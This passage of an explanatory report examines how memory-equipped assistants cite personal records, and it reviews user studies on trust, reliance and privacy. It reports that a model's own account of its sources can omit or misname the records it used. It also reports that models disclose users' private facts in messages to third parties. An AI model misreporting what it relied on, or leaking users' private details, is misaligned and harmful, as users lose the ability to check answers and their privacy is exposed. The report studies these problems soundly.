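Outsiders could test for omissions without seeing OpenAI's logs. In a test account, a researcher could mention the parking allowance in one chat and the usual driving time in another, then ask when to leave. If only the driving chat appeared as a source, the researcher could delete the parking chat, wait, and ask the question again several times. A consistent change in the departure time would show that the source list was incomplete. If the time stayed the same, the result would be inconclusive, because ChatGPT might have copied the parking allowance into its memory before the deletion.

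Gemini has a feature that resembles the removal tests. When an answer is personalized, the user can select "Try without personalization", and Gemini writes another answer without the personal data. For the clinic question, the second answer would presumably lack the appointment time. Comparing the two answers indicates whether the personal data as a whole made a difference, but not which record did.

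ChatGPT users can do something similar by asking the question again in a temporary chat with personalization off. OpenAI may still use limited personal context in these chats for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

### A retrieval log or the model's own account

A source list can come from a retrieval log or from the model's own account. Users can rely on the log for the search terms and results, because software records them during the search, whatever the model writes afterwards. The model's account can omit a record that mattered or name one that didn't, as in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

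For the clinic question, a log might list five chats that mention the clinic, although only one contains the parking allowance. The model's account might cite only that chat. A correct account would be more convenient than the log, but the user couldn't tell from the account whether it was correct.

Claude provides the clearest example of a log. When it searches past chats, the search appears in the conversation as a tool call, which is a request from the model to another program. In September 2025, Simon Willison, who writes about language models, identified two such tools in an earlier version, one for searching past conversations and one for retrieving recent ones. He found them by asking Claude to list its tools, so his evidence was the model's own account. That account was probably reliable, because a model receives descriptions of its tools in its input and Claude only had to copy them.

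Seeing the search can help a user understand why it failed. If Claude searched for "hospital" and the user had always written "clinic", the user could suggest the other word. A search may also fail because the information is in a chat that Claude doesn't search. From an ordinary chat, Claude can't search chats that belong to a project, and it never searches incognito chats. According to a newer version of the help article, Anthropic also designed Claude not to search chats in which it used the customer's linked financial accounts.

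After a search, Claude's answer includes citations that link to the original chats, with an option to delete them. Anthropic doesn't explain how Claude selects the chats it cites, so the citations could come from the log or from the model.

Users can read, edit or delete each stored topic in the settings, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that a correction to one topic applies to every later conversation. Anthropic describes citations for past chats but not for topics, so a user who sees a wrong parking allowance may have to look through the topics to find the one it came from.

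A retrieval log is little help when the model receives the same memory every time. Claude's older memory supplied the same summary to every new conversation outside a project. A log of what entered the model's input would have listed that summary under every answer, even when it was irrelevant. To cite one fact from the summary as the basis for an answer, an assistant has to rely on the model's account or run the model again without that fact.

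### Labels, icons and "clickable receipts"

When Gemini gained access to past chats, Citron (2025), a product director at Google, wrote that it "may indicate" when it used them. It does this with a "Previous chats" label under the answer. Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label may occasionally appear by mistake. A label taken straight from a log would be wrong only if the software had a bug, so the warning suggests that a model's judgment is involved. Google doesn't explain how Gemini produces the label.

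Google says that when Gemini uses information from connected apps, it will try to reference or explain what it used, and that users can ask for more if it doesn't. An explanation given on request comes after the answer, so it may be a post-rationalization. It can still be useful if it names an email that the user can open and compare with the answer.

Google also shows small icons for Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search beside personalized text. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported in early 2026 that the icons appear in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. Its article is inconsistent about whether they identify single emails and photos or only the app. Glenn Gabe, a consultant quoted in the article, tried them in AI Mode and found that tapping an icon brought up citations that linked to the information or photos.

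The French company Mistral AI made the strongest promise, for its assistant Le Chat. *Make Memory work for you* (2025) told users that they would always see which memory was in use, where it came from and why it was relevant, and compared this to "clickable receipts". A log could supply the memory and its source, but explaining its relevance requires judgment, so a model probably writes that part. The same announcement listed clearer information about which memory was used, and when, among planned improvements, so the receipts may have been less complete at launch than the promise implied.

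The table compares the four assistants by what their makers describe. The column for Le Chat reflects its launch in September 2025.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Le Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence with each answer | sources, when it uses personal context | searches and citations for past chats | label for past chats, icons for connected apps | memory in use, with a link |
| Log or model's account | not explained | log for searches, not explained for citations | model's account for explanations, not explained for labels | not explained |
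| Opening the evidence | yes | yes, for past chats | yes, for connected apps | yes |
| Correcting it | saved memories from the source list, the summary in settings | topics in settings or by telling Claude | by editing the memory summary | by editing the list of memories |

None of the four companies mentions a date when describing what appears with a source. The user may find one by opening the chat or email, but would have to do so for each item. A date in the list would show whether a parking allowance was from last month or three years ago.

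### Whether a saved memory matches what the user said

A user who opens a saved memory sees what ChatGPT stored, which may differ from what the user said. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in real accounts. Eighty regular ChatGPT users donated chat histories they had obtained under the GDPR, the European data protection law that gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries from 1,058 conversations, belonging to 65 of the users.

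ChatGPT stored each memory by calling a tool, and the exported history included that call. The researchers traced each call to the user message just before it. The exports therefore contained enough information to reconstruct a link between a memory and its conversation, although OpenAI had described memories as not linked to specific conversations. At least for these memories, citing the original message was technically possible.

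Only 84 of the entries (4%) followed a message that explicitly asked the assistant to remember, forget or save something. The search looked for typical phrases, so it may have missed requests worded differently. Even so, users had evidently not asked for most of the memories, and may first learn that a memory exists when it appears as a source.

By the paper's definition, its headline figure of 84% is the average share of a memory's words that also appeared in the user's history, which included earlier memories. The paper reports this figure as the share of memories "directly grounded" in what users said.

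This is weak evidence. Suppose a user writes "My father had a clinic appointment every Monday", and the assistant stores "Has a clinic appointment every Monday" as a fact about the user. Five of the six stored words are in the message, an overlap of 83%, but the memory is about the wrong person. If "has" occurs anywhere else in the history, the overlap is 100%.

The researchers also had GPT-4o rate how well each memory followed from the user's text, from 1 (unsupported or contradicted) to 5 (directly stated). They used four amounts of text.

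| Text compared with the memory | Average word overlap | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The message that triggered it | 47% | 3.4 |
| The conversation up to that point | 63% | 4.11 |
| The same, with earlier memories from that conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| The same, with memories from past conversations | 84% | 4.25 |

Overlap rose seven points in the third row but the rating did not improve, which is another reason to distrust overlap as a measure. The rating improved most between the first two rows, so a citation that opened only the triggering message would often leave out surrounding conversation that the user needs.

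With the most text available, GPT-4o rated 77% of the memories as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. These ratings are better evidence than the overlap. Dash and colleagues checked a sample of 50 memories by hand and agreed with the model about 94% of the time.

Memories received low ratings for different reasons. When a user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana, which is a guess. Another user asked for a more interesting job for someone who was apparently a fictional character, and ChatGPT stored that the person was now a creative director for a fashion brand. The request hadn't mentioned that job, so ChatGPT may have stored its own suggestion. Other low ratings were probably undeserved. In one case, ChatGPT stored a user's name after the user uploaded a file, but GPT-4o had no access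 to the file.

None of these measures involved asking users whether a memory was true. A memory could match a message exactly and still be wrong, for instance if the user was writing on behalf of a friend. The study covers how ChatGPT creates memories, not whether it uses or cites them properly. Its 80 participants were mostly from the United States and Europe and had at least 100 conversations each, so the rates could differ for other users.

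Sometimes the original evidence is not kept. The Meetings plugin that OpenAI released in September 2026 takes notes on what people say and deletes the audio once the notes are ready. This protects the people in the meeting, but the user cannot check a doubtful word in the notes against the recording.

### When the assistant rewrites its own records

The donated histories contain the older kind of saved memory, which ChatGPT wrote during a conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system that began to replace it in June 2026. In the new system, a background process combines information from many chats and keeps revising the result. A memory may come from several conversations, so its citation would have to lead to all of them.

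This process reduces the number of outdated memories. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own scores for staying accurate over time, which rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. The system still failed about a quarter of the time by that measure, so users have good reason to look at the source of a personal answer. The scores don't cover the source list.

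The revisions can also introduce errors. In OpenAI's example, the memory "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" when the trip ends. The new version is inferred from a plan the user mentioned, and it would be false if the user had canceled the trip without telling ChatGPT. As with converted dates, the citation should keep the user's original words beside the new version.

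## Experiments on how people use citations

An experiment on a display like ChatGPT's source panel has to measure how often people accept right and wrong answers, not just how much they trust the assistant. Otherwise, it can't show whether the display helps people catch mistakes or only makes them trust the answers more.

People already wanted evidence from personal assistants in 2008, when Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton published interviews with test users of CALO, a learning assistant for office work. They identified eight themes that affected trust, including provenance, and concluded that an assistant able to explain itself could address most of the users' concerns. Such interviews show what people want, but not whether they would use the explanations or judge answers better with them.

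### Citations and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and software cut them to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers. Hovering over a number revealed a web address. For some people, the addresses came from a web search for the text of the answer. For others, they came from earlier participants' questions and were unrelated to the answer.

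| Citations | Average trust rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.73 |
| 1 | 8.10 |
| 5 | 8.17 |

Because the assignment was random, the citations probably caused the rise of about 0.4 points. Five citations were not significantly better than one. The analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, so the result is less certain than it looks.

There is only weak evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract that trust rose even with random citations. In the regression, relevant citations raised the rating by 0.39 points over no citations, and random ones scored 0.27 lower than relevant ones. Random citations therefore raised the rating by only about 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. The only direct test against answers without citations covers random citations that people had checked, and it found no significant difference (7.55 against 7.73).

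The gap in ratings between relevant and random citations is odd, because people didn't hover on about 90% of the answers with citations, and without hovering they saw the same numbered markers in both groups. To explain the whole gap, hovering would have to lower the ratings of checked answers by almost three points, but checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. Much of the gap may therefore come from chance differences between the people in the two groups. The safer conclusion is that people trusted answers with citations more, mostly without finding out what the citations were.

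Participants hovered over a citation for 193 of 1,976 answers and rated those answers lower. Checking was not randomly assigned, so participants may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or seeing the web address may have made them doubt it. Ding and colleagues favor the first explanation because they regard checking as a sign of low trust. Consistent with this, people who had checked a random citation did not rate later answers significantly lower.

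*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* describes a 2024 user study by Do and colleagues in which citations also raised trust, with no significant difference between inline citations and highlighting. But more trust is an improvement only if the answers are right, and Ding and colleagues didn't score whether the chatbot's were.

### Reliance on right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, controlled whether the answers were right. They first watched 16 people answer factual and math questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. In the first round, ChatGPT's initial answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and people submitted the same wrong answer in 9 of them. Over two rounds, people overcame a wrong answer 11 times and had checked sources in 7 of those cases.

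The main experiment had 308 participants and was preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their plan before collecting data. Each participant answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three web links. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves. The table shows how often they agreed with Theta.

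| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers had no explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The difference between these effects was statistically significant, and it is the best evidence here that sources can help people judge answers rather than just trust them. Explanations alone raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

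Most assistants explain their answers by default, so the last two rows are the more realistic comparison. Adding sources to an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%, about the same as with neither an explanation nor sources.

The value of adding explanations to sources depends on how often the assistant is right. On these numbers, people would answer more questions correctly with both than with sources alone if Theta were right more than about 57% of the time. A good assistant is right much more often than that, but its users would also accept more of its mistakes than with sources alone. The exact threshold applies only to questions like these, which the researchers chose because fewer than half of the people in a pilot got them right.

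Sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation. Average confidence was 4.92 out of 7 without sources and 5.43 with them, although 68% of the answers people submitted with sources were wrong.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who hadn't. People chose whether to click, so the difference may be due to careful people clicking more. Those who clicked still answered wrongly 63% of the time, even though the linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant. When a link goes to a whole page, the user still has to find the relevant sentence.

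In the think-aloud study, nine of the 16 participants took ChatGPT's explanations as a more or less accurate account of how it had reached its answers, and two of them got this impression from the sources. One said that a citation implies the information came from that source. Users may therefore assume that a citation is faithful when the assistant has only established that it is correct. A label such as "this email also gives 15:00" might prevent this misunderstanding, but Kim and colleagues didn't test different labels.

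### How often people open sources

For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked nine chatbots the same 30 questions and collected 1,517 references. The number of references per answer varied widely. In repeated tests, Claude gave exactly ten every time, while DeepSeek averaged 2.1. Ouyang and Narechania used five dimensions to describe how the chatbots display references.

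| Dimension | Options, with the number of chatbots that used each |
|---|---|
| Place on the screen | in the text 9, sidebar 6, footer 5, header 2 |
| Position relative to the answer | within it 7, before it 2, after it 2 |
| Information shown | web address 8, icon 7, text 7, number 5 |
| Interface element | button 6, dropdown 5, tooltip 5, popover 4, card 3 |
| Interaction | click 9, hover 7, highlight 3 |

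Twelve undergraduates then used all nine chatbots. Their task was to judge whether the answers were accurate, but nobody told them to look at the references. Hover and click rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Most average satisfaction ratings were nevertheless above 4 out of 5.

Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots. The data on the displays date from July 1–7, 2025, and all nine companies may have changed their designs since then. Still, the students' task was to judge accuracy, so it is striking that they looked at the evidence so rarely.

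People click citations even less often when nobody has set them a task. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked a cited source in 1% of visits to Google results pages with an AI Overview, a generated answer to the search. On pages without one, they clicked a search result in 15% of visits. The 1% is probably slightly too low because it counts only clicks on the first three links in each overview.

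How often people click on sources also depends on the setting. Participants in the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues clicked 64% of the time with a researcher watching, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Designers should expect rates closer to the lower figures and put anything essential where the user will see it without clicking.

### Where to put the evidence

Two experiments compared the same four layouts. In both, people wrote a short essay on a policy question with help from an assistant that searched the web. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) had 394 participants, including a group that saw no sources. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) had 372 participants and measured how long they read the sources they opened.

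| Layout | Hovers over source cards per person (2025) | Seconds spent reading sources (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| List that the user has to open | 3.8 | 69 |
| Card that appears when hovering over a citation | 5.2 | 23 |
| List below the answer | 26.7 | 41 |
| Sidebar next to the cited sentences | 24.0 | 52 |

People hovered far more over cards that were always visible, but a cursor can cross a large card without the user reading it. In every layout of the 2025 experiment, people clicked less than once on average. They clicked most with the list they had to open (0.85 times) and least with the hover cards (0.32 times).

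He and Liu suggest that people who make the effort to open a list are more committed to reading it. The low figures for hover cards may also mean that a short preview often gave people what they needed. If so, a designer who counted only clicks would wrongly reject the preview. Reading times varied widely between people, and participants in the 2026 experiment had to cite at least four sources, so ordinary users would probably read less.

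The layout had no significant effect on trust in the 2026 experiment, but it did affect the essays, which were scored automatically for critical thinking. With few citations, the sidebar group scored lower than the group that had to open a list. The sidebar group did relatively better as the assistant showed more citations and, according to the regression, overtook the other group at around 18. The average session had about 26. Nobody randomized the number of citations, so this is only a rough guide, but an answer with seven citations, like the one about the clinic, probably has too few to need a sidebar.

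In the 2025 experiment, people with the sidebar moved further toward agreeing with the claim they were writing about than people who saw no sources. Prominent evidence can persuade people as well as inform them, which is a problem if the evidence is out of date.

### How long checking takes

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to save users time. The model writes a reference to a field in a table, such as a team's points, and software fills in the value. Each number filled in this way links to the cell it came from.

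In one experiment, 60 people decided whether summaries of basketball games matched a table of statistics. Some summaries contained a planted error. When people could hover over a number to see its source, they took 20% less time and found errors just as often. They also felt 5% more confident.

An assistant could fill in "15:00" from the calendar entry in the same way. The link would then be faithful for that value, because software copied it from the cited record. But the model could still choose the wrong field or write something false around the value.

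Links can also make people careless. *HoT* (2025) describes a method that highlights phrases in an answer and the matching facts in the question. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers, either with or without the highlights.

| | With highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 55% | 72% |

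The highlights cut the students' time by a quarter but made them miss more errors. If 95 of 100 answers were right, people judging them at the same error rates would accept an average of 2.3 of the five wrong answers with highlights and 1.4 without. They would also reject fewer right answers with highlights, about 15 instead of 20, so they would judge more answers correctly overall. But the highlights would not be worth using if accepting a wrong answer meant missing an appointment.

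The results for the two methods may differ because the errors were in different places. In the basketball summaries, the planted error was a wrong value, and the link led to the cell that value came from. Highlights show that an answer uses facts from the question, but the mistake may be in the reasoning that connects them. In the clinic answer, highlighting "36 minutes" and "10 minutes" would not reveal a mistake in the subtraction.

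More detailed evidence can lower people's trust in a model without changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits an answer and its source papers into separate claims, matches the answer's claims with the papers', and marks claims that lack support. Twenty-six researchers edited generated text with this interface and with ordinary citations. They trusted the model significantly less with the detailed interface but relied on its text just as much, measured by how much they changed it. Participants liked the idea, but the extra information cluttered the screen, and they had limited time.

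It is still unclear how much text a citation should point to, because none of these experiments timed people checking the same answers with citations to documents, sentences and phrases. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that whole sentences contain irrelevant words that take time to read, yet can still leave out information the reader needs. In its example, the cited sentence gives the year 1981 but doesn't identify the reef.

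Very short citations are also harder for models to get right. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) reports that models did worse when they had to cite single sentences. For answers with few citations, blocks of about four to eight sentences worked best. The paper describes how to balance what suits models with what suits readers as an open question, and recommends measuring how often and how quickly people verify each item.

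For the parking correction, an assistant could show the whole sentence, "Allow ten minutes to park at the clinic", with "ten minutes" in bold, and let the user open the surrounding conversation.

Small time savings matter because they determine which checks are worthwhile. Suppose missing an appointment wastes an hour. A check that takes one minute is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 60 chance of preventing that loss. If a preview cuts the check to five seconds, the chance only has to exceed 1 in 720.

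### From web pages to personal records

None of these studies tested citations to a user's own records. The experiments on trust, reliance, clicking and layout all used web sources, and the studies of verification used research papers, a table of basketball statistics and the text of short questions. REMORA's pilot came closer, but its conversations were scripted and it did not compare answers with and without citations.

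The results may not carry over to assistants that cite a user's own records. Kim and colleagues chose questions that people couldn't answer, whereas users often know roughly when an appointment is and might notice a wrong time without opening the source. Users should also find it easier to recognize their own messages than to judge an unfamiliar website. But they may trust a record too quickly because it is theirs, and an email about an earlier booking looks just as genuine as one about the current booking.

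A suitable experiment could let volunteers use an assistant for a few weeks and then ask them about past events, so that a wrong answer does no harm. Some of the assistant's answers would contain an outdated value. The researchers would randomly show each person no citations, bare labels, or short quotes with dates, then count the wrong answers people accepted and the right ones they rejected, and measure the time people took. The questions should include facts the volunteers had forgotten, since that is when they most need an assistant with a memory.

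### What to show for the clinic answer

Until someone runs such an experiment, the choice of display has to rest on the web studies and some common sense. The first screen could look like this:

> I suggest leaving at 14:14 for your 15:00 appointment. That allows 36 minutes for the drive, the average of four trips that took 31 to 43 minutes, and 10 minutes for parking, based on your correction of March 3. All four trips started from your old address.

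This shows people the calculation and the doubtful assumption without a click. Seven separate labels would take up about as much room and would mainly show most users that evidence exists.

| When | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At once | inputs and calculation, date of the correction, warning about the address | most people won't open anything |
| On request | sentence from the email, calendar entry, the four trips, old parking value | useful to someone who doubts one part |
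| Never with this answer | retrieved records that played no part, numerical influence scores | more to read without helping the user check |

The first screen should also show conflicts. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People agreed with Theta 69.7% of the time when they saw one of these, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers had not planned these contradictions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed. But if the email gives 15:00 and the calendar gives 15:30, showing both times is much more likely to prompt a check than showing two labels that look the same.

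Evidence shown on request should open at the relevant sentence, with its date, rather than at the top of an email or long chat. Hovering doesn't work on most phones, so a preview there has to open with a tap. Records in the "never" row should still be available in the memory settings, where the user can correct or delete them.

An assistant could also vary how much it shows. Someone who drives to the same clinic every week doesn't need to see the full calculation each time. The assistant should show it again when an input changes, such as the starting address, even if the departure time stays the same.

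## Studies of privacy when personal evidence is shown

Citations show users what the assistant has stored about them, but they also put private records on a screen, in a spoken reply or in a chat with other people.

An assistant's settings may not show users everything it has stored. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika personal details of invented users that a model was unlikely to guess. Judging by the assistants' answers to later questions, the memories that users could view covered about 20% fewer details on average than the assistants had stored. If a detail is missing from the settings, a citation may be the user's only sign that the assistant has it.

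### What users believe about memory

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. The interviews revealed four beliefs about how the memory works, and a citation would affect each one differently.

| Belief | What a cited memory could show |
|---|---|
| Memory lasts only as long as one conversation | a source from an older conversation |
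| Conversations become part of the model's training data | a separate record, but not whether the company also trains on it |
| The assistant selects and summarizes what to keep | the summary beside the original message |
| No clear idea | one concrete example |

The riskiest belief is that the assistant forgets everything when a conversation ends, because people who hold it may share things they would otherwise keep to themselves. Seeing the assistant cite a source from last month would immediately correct this belief.

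One participant complained that ChatGPT shows when it updates a memory but not which memory it uses, and wondered whether it uses all of them. Another thought it was necessary to show which memory is used. ChatGPT's source list now partly addresses this complaint. Zhang and colleagues suggest footnotes or pop-up notes that also explain why the assistant used a memory.

Participants also asked to approve memories before the assistant stores them, to see which memory an update replaces, and to set a date for deletion. Some wanted to switch between identities or use only certain memories for a task. Either option would also limit what a citation can expose. For example, in a "work" identity, the assistant would not retrieve the clinic's email, so it could not display the email in a meeting, but it also could not use it to work out when the user should leave.

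The participants were 19 to 27 years old and mostly well educated, so other groups may have different beliefs. The interviews also can't show how many people would use these controls. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more control means more effort for the user.

### Citing a conclusion about the user

Participants in these interviews also worried about what an assistant might conclude from their messages. Monteiro and colleagues studied how people reacted to such conclusions, using the tool that traces each one to its source. Participants supplied their ChatGPT histories, and the software drew conclusions in six categories, such as interests, relationships and goals. In each category, participants picked one conclusion that stood out, and the software added the most sensitive of the others. Each person therefore rated 12 conclusions, except one who rated 11, for a total of 215.

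The average comfort rating was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Conclusions that people found intrusive but not surprising averaged 3.17 for comfort, while those they found both intrusive and surprising averaged 1.74. These averages cover only 12 and 23 conclusions, respectively, but surprise was also associated with lower comfort in a statistical model of all the ratings.

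Comfort also depended on who would use the conclusion. It averaged 3.75 for the company that runs the assistant, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act for the user. An assistant that asks another company's tool to book a taxi should therefore send the pickup time without the evidence behind it.

Participants rated 166 of the 215 conclusions (77%) as accurate. They were uncomfortable with 15 of these, and with 22 they rated as inaccurate. One wrong conclusion came from a job description that a participant had pasted into the chat. The software had treated a detail in the job description as a fact about the participant.

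This error shows why a cited conclusion is harder to check than a cited statement. Users can check a statement by deciding whether they said it and whether it is still true. For a conclusion, they also have to judge whether it follows from the messages, whether those messages were about them, and whether they want the assistant to use it. Suppose the assistant concludes from the four trips to the clinic that the user has a chronic illness. The trip records are accurate, but the user may have been driving a relative. The citation should therefore let the user reject the conclusion without deleting the trip records.

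Unlike a cited message, which repeats what the user once typed, a displayed conclusion may be new to the user, who could first see it with someone else in the room. Participants in this study could view their conclusions without sharing their screen, so their comfort ratings may be too high for a shared setting. The researchers' software drew the conclusions, and ChatGPT may draw different ones.

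### Facts that reach the wrong person

Under the theory of contextual integrity, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting. Telling a doctor about a symptom is normal, but mentioning it in a letter to a landlord is not. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with a memory make this distinction.

The researchers invented ten people, with an average of 147 personal facts each, and had models write messages for them, such as a loan application. For each message, GPT-5 labeled facts as necessary or inappropriate while playing people with three different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. Each model wrote every message five times.

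| Model | Facts it disclosed inappropriately at least once | Necessary facts it included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The middle column shows the worst case, in which a fact counts if it appeared in any of the five versions of any message where it didn't belong. For GPT-5, the figure was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when it wrote each message five times. Small risks add up. If each of 40 messages has an independent 1% chance of disclosing a fact, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%.

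Models often chose the right subject but included too much detail. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 gave 81.7% of the necessary financial facts and 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. One message to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus. Instructions to protect privacy reduced inappropriate disclosures but also made the model leave out more of the necessary facts.

These models are now old, and training can help. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small model's rate of inappropriate disclosure after 48 tasks was about 26% before training and stayed below 5% afterward. Newer large models still make such mistakes. In an example from *PrivacyAlign* (2026), GPT-5.5 included an organization's bank balance in a grant request. This example was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

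The exact rates in *CIMemories* also depend on labels that people might dispute. *PrivacyAlign* used GPT-5.5 to recreate the labels because the originals weren't public. Some of the new labels classified an applicant's therapy as necessary to share with an admissions committee. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also found many labels missing from the released data.

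None of these tests involved citations, which could reveal private information even when the message itself does not. An assistant might write to the user's manager, "I have to leave at 14:14 today", and attach a link to the clinic's email. The software should show citations in a draft only to the user and remove them before the message is sent. Removing them would not stop leaks in the message itself. When Jarin and colleagues tested whether Gemini would reveal stored details in emails to another person, they measured a leakage rate of 31.9%.

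### Harmless records that reveal something together

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. A public directory entry in a third conversation shows that the code stands for a counseling program at a particular clinic. Together, the three records show when and where the user is going to counseling, though none of them reveals this alone. An assistant might then mention the counseling in a packing list, where it isn't needed.

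The researchers tested six memory systems on 288 invented cases of this kind. A small model wrote three answers for each case, and a case counted only if at least two of them stated the complete secret. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when the model received the full history.

A complete citation could reveal the same secret even if the answer didn't. If the date, the code and the directory entry all appeared under the packing list, anyone reading them could infer the secret. Software that checks each record separately for sensitive content would approve all three, so it has to check the cited records together.

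### Influence without a mention

An assistant could avoid these displays by using a record without citing or mentioning it, but the record could still leave traces in the answer. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, measured such traces with a guessing game:

1. A model receives a selection of memories that may or may not include a particular one.
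2. The guesser sends the model ordinary requests and reads its replies.
3. The guesser decides whether that memory was in the model's input.

The score is

advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

The true-positive rate is how often the guesser answers "yes" when the memory was there, and the false-positive rate is how often it answers "yes" when it wasn't. A guesser that always answers "yes" has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, and a perfect guesser has an advantage of 1.

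The researchers used 15 memories about one invented person from *CIMemories* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write the messages. They compared two models that guessed whether each memory had been in Claude's input. One was a language model that looked for explicit mentions of the memory, and the other was a small model trained for this task on Claude's messages.

| Guesser | True positives | False positives | Advantage |
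|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for explicit mentions | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 |
| Trained on Claude's messages | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 |

In one case, Claude wrote an email explaining changes in the person's productivity. The trained guesser correctly detected a memory about two books on adoption. The email mentioned neither book, so a reader checking it for private information would have missed this.

The trained guesser was far from reliable, answering "yes" in almost a third of the cases without the memory. When the researchers made it as cautious as the other guesser, with 2.4% false positives, it detected 14.0% of the memories, compared with the other guesser's 8.2%. It has to be told which memory to look for and needs many training examples, so a colleague glancing at a screen could not do the same. The experiment covers only one invented person.

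Even so, the result shows that hiding a citation doesn't hide the record's influence. Telling the model not to reveal the record may not help either. In separate tests with secret numbers, Fairoze and colleagues found that more forceful instructions to protect a number often made it easier to recover from the model's other output. If a record must not affect what other people see, the safest course is to leave it out of the model's input.

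Someone can infer the evidence behind the clinic answer without using statistics. If they know that the drive takes 36 minutes and parking takes 10, they can work out from "Leave at 14:14" that the user has to be somewhere at 15:00.

### The clinic answer on a shared screen

If the user is sharing their screen in a work meeting when the assistant's answer about the clinic appears, the answer and its citations could show colleagues the appointment, the clinic's name and perhaps a sentence from the email. An assistant can show less in several ways, but each makes the answer harder to check.

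With an owner-only display, colleagues would see just this:

> Leave at 14:14.

The user could open the evidence after the meeting, but by then it might be too late to catch a mistake. Sending the evidence to the user's phone would avoid the delay. A smart speaker could likewise announce the time and send the rest to the phone. Other people who depend on the answer still couldn't check it. A partner who was driving, for example, wouldn't learn that the parking allowance came from the user's own correction.

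An owner-only display works only if the assistant knows who is present. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes storing with each record the group of people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The model receives the record only if

current viewers ⊆ original audience,

which means that everyone present now was also in that group. If the software can't tell who is present, it uses only public records.

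The rule keeps a private record out of the input as well as the citations, so it can also change the answer. Suppose the user and a partner plan the trip in a shared chat, and the partner was already in the audience for every record except K1, the parking correction. The assistant would leave out K1, go back to the old allowance of 5 minutes, and suggest 14:19. An owner-only display would give the better time of 14:14, but that time would depend on a private record.

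Liu's system responds "not found" whether a requested record is hidden or doesn't exist, so other people can't learn that a private record exists. But the user also can't tell in the shared chat whether the assistant has lost a correction or is hiding it, and has to ask again in private.

No forbidden record reached the model in any of Liu's 79 invented scenarios. Liu notes that this result follows from the rule and doesn't measure how well the rule would withstand real attacks. The system also needs a correct list of participants. Chat software usually has one, but a smart speaker in a kitchen doesn't, and a laptop can't easily detect someone standing behind the user.

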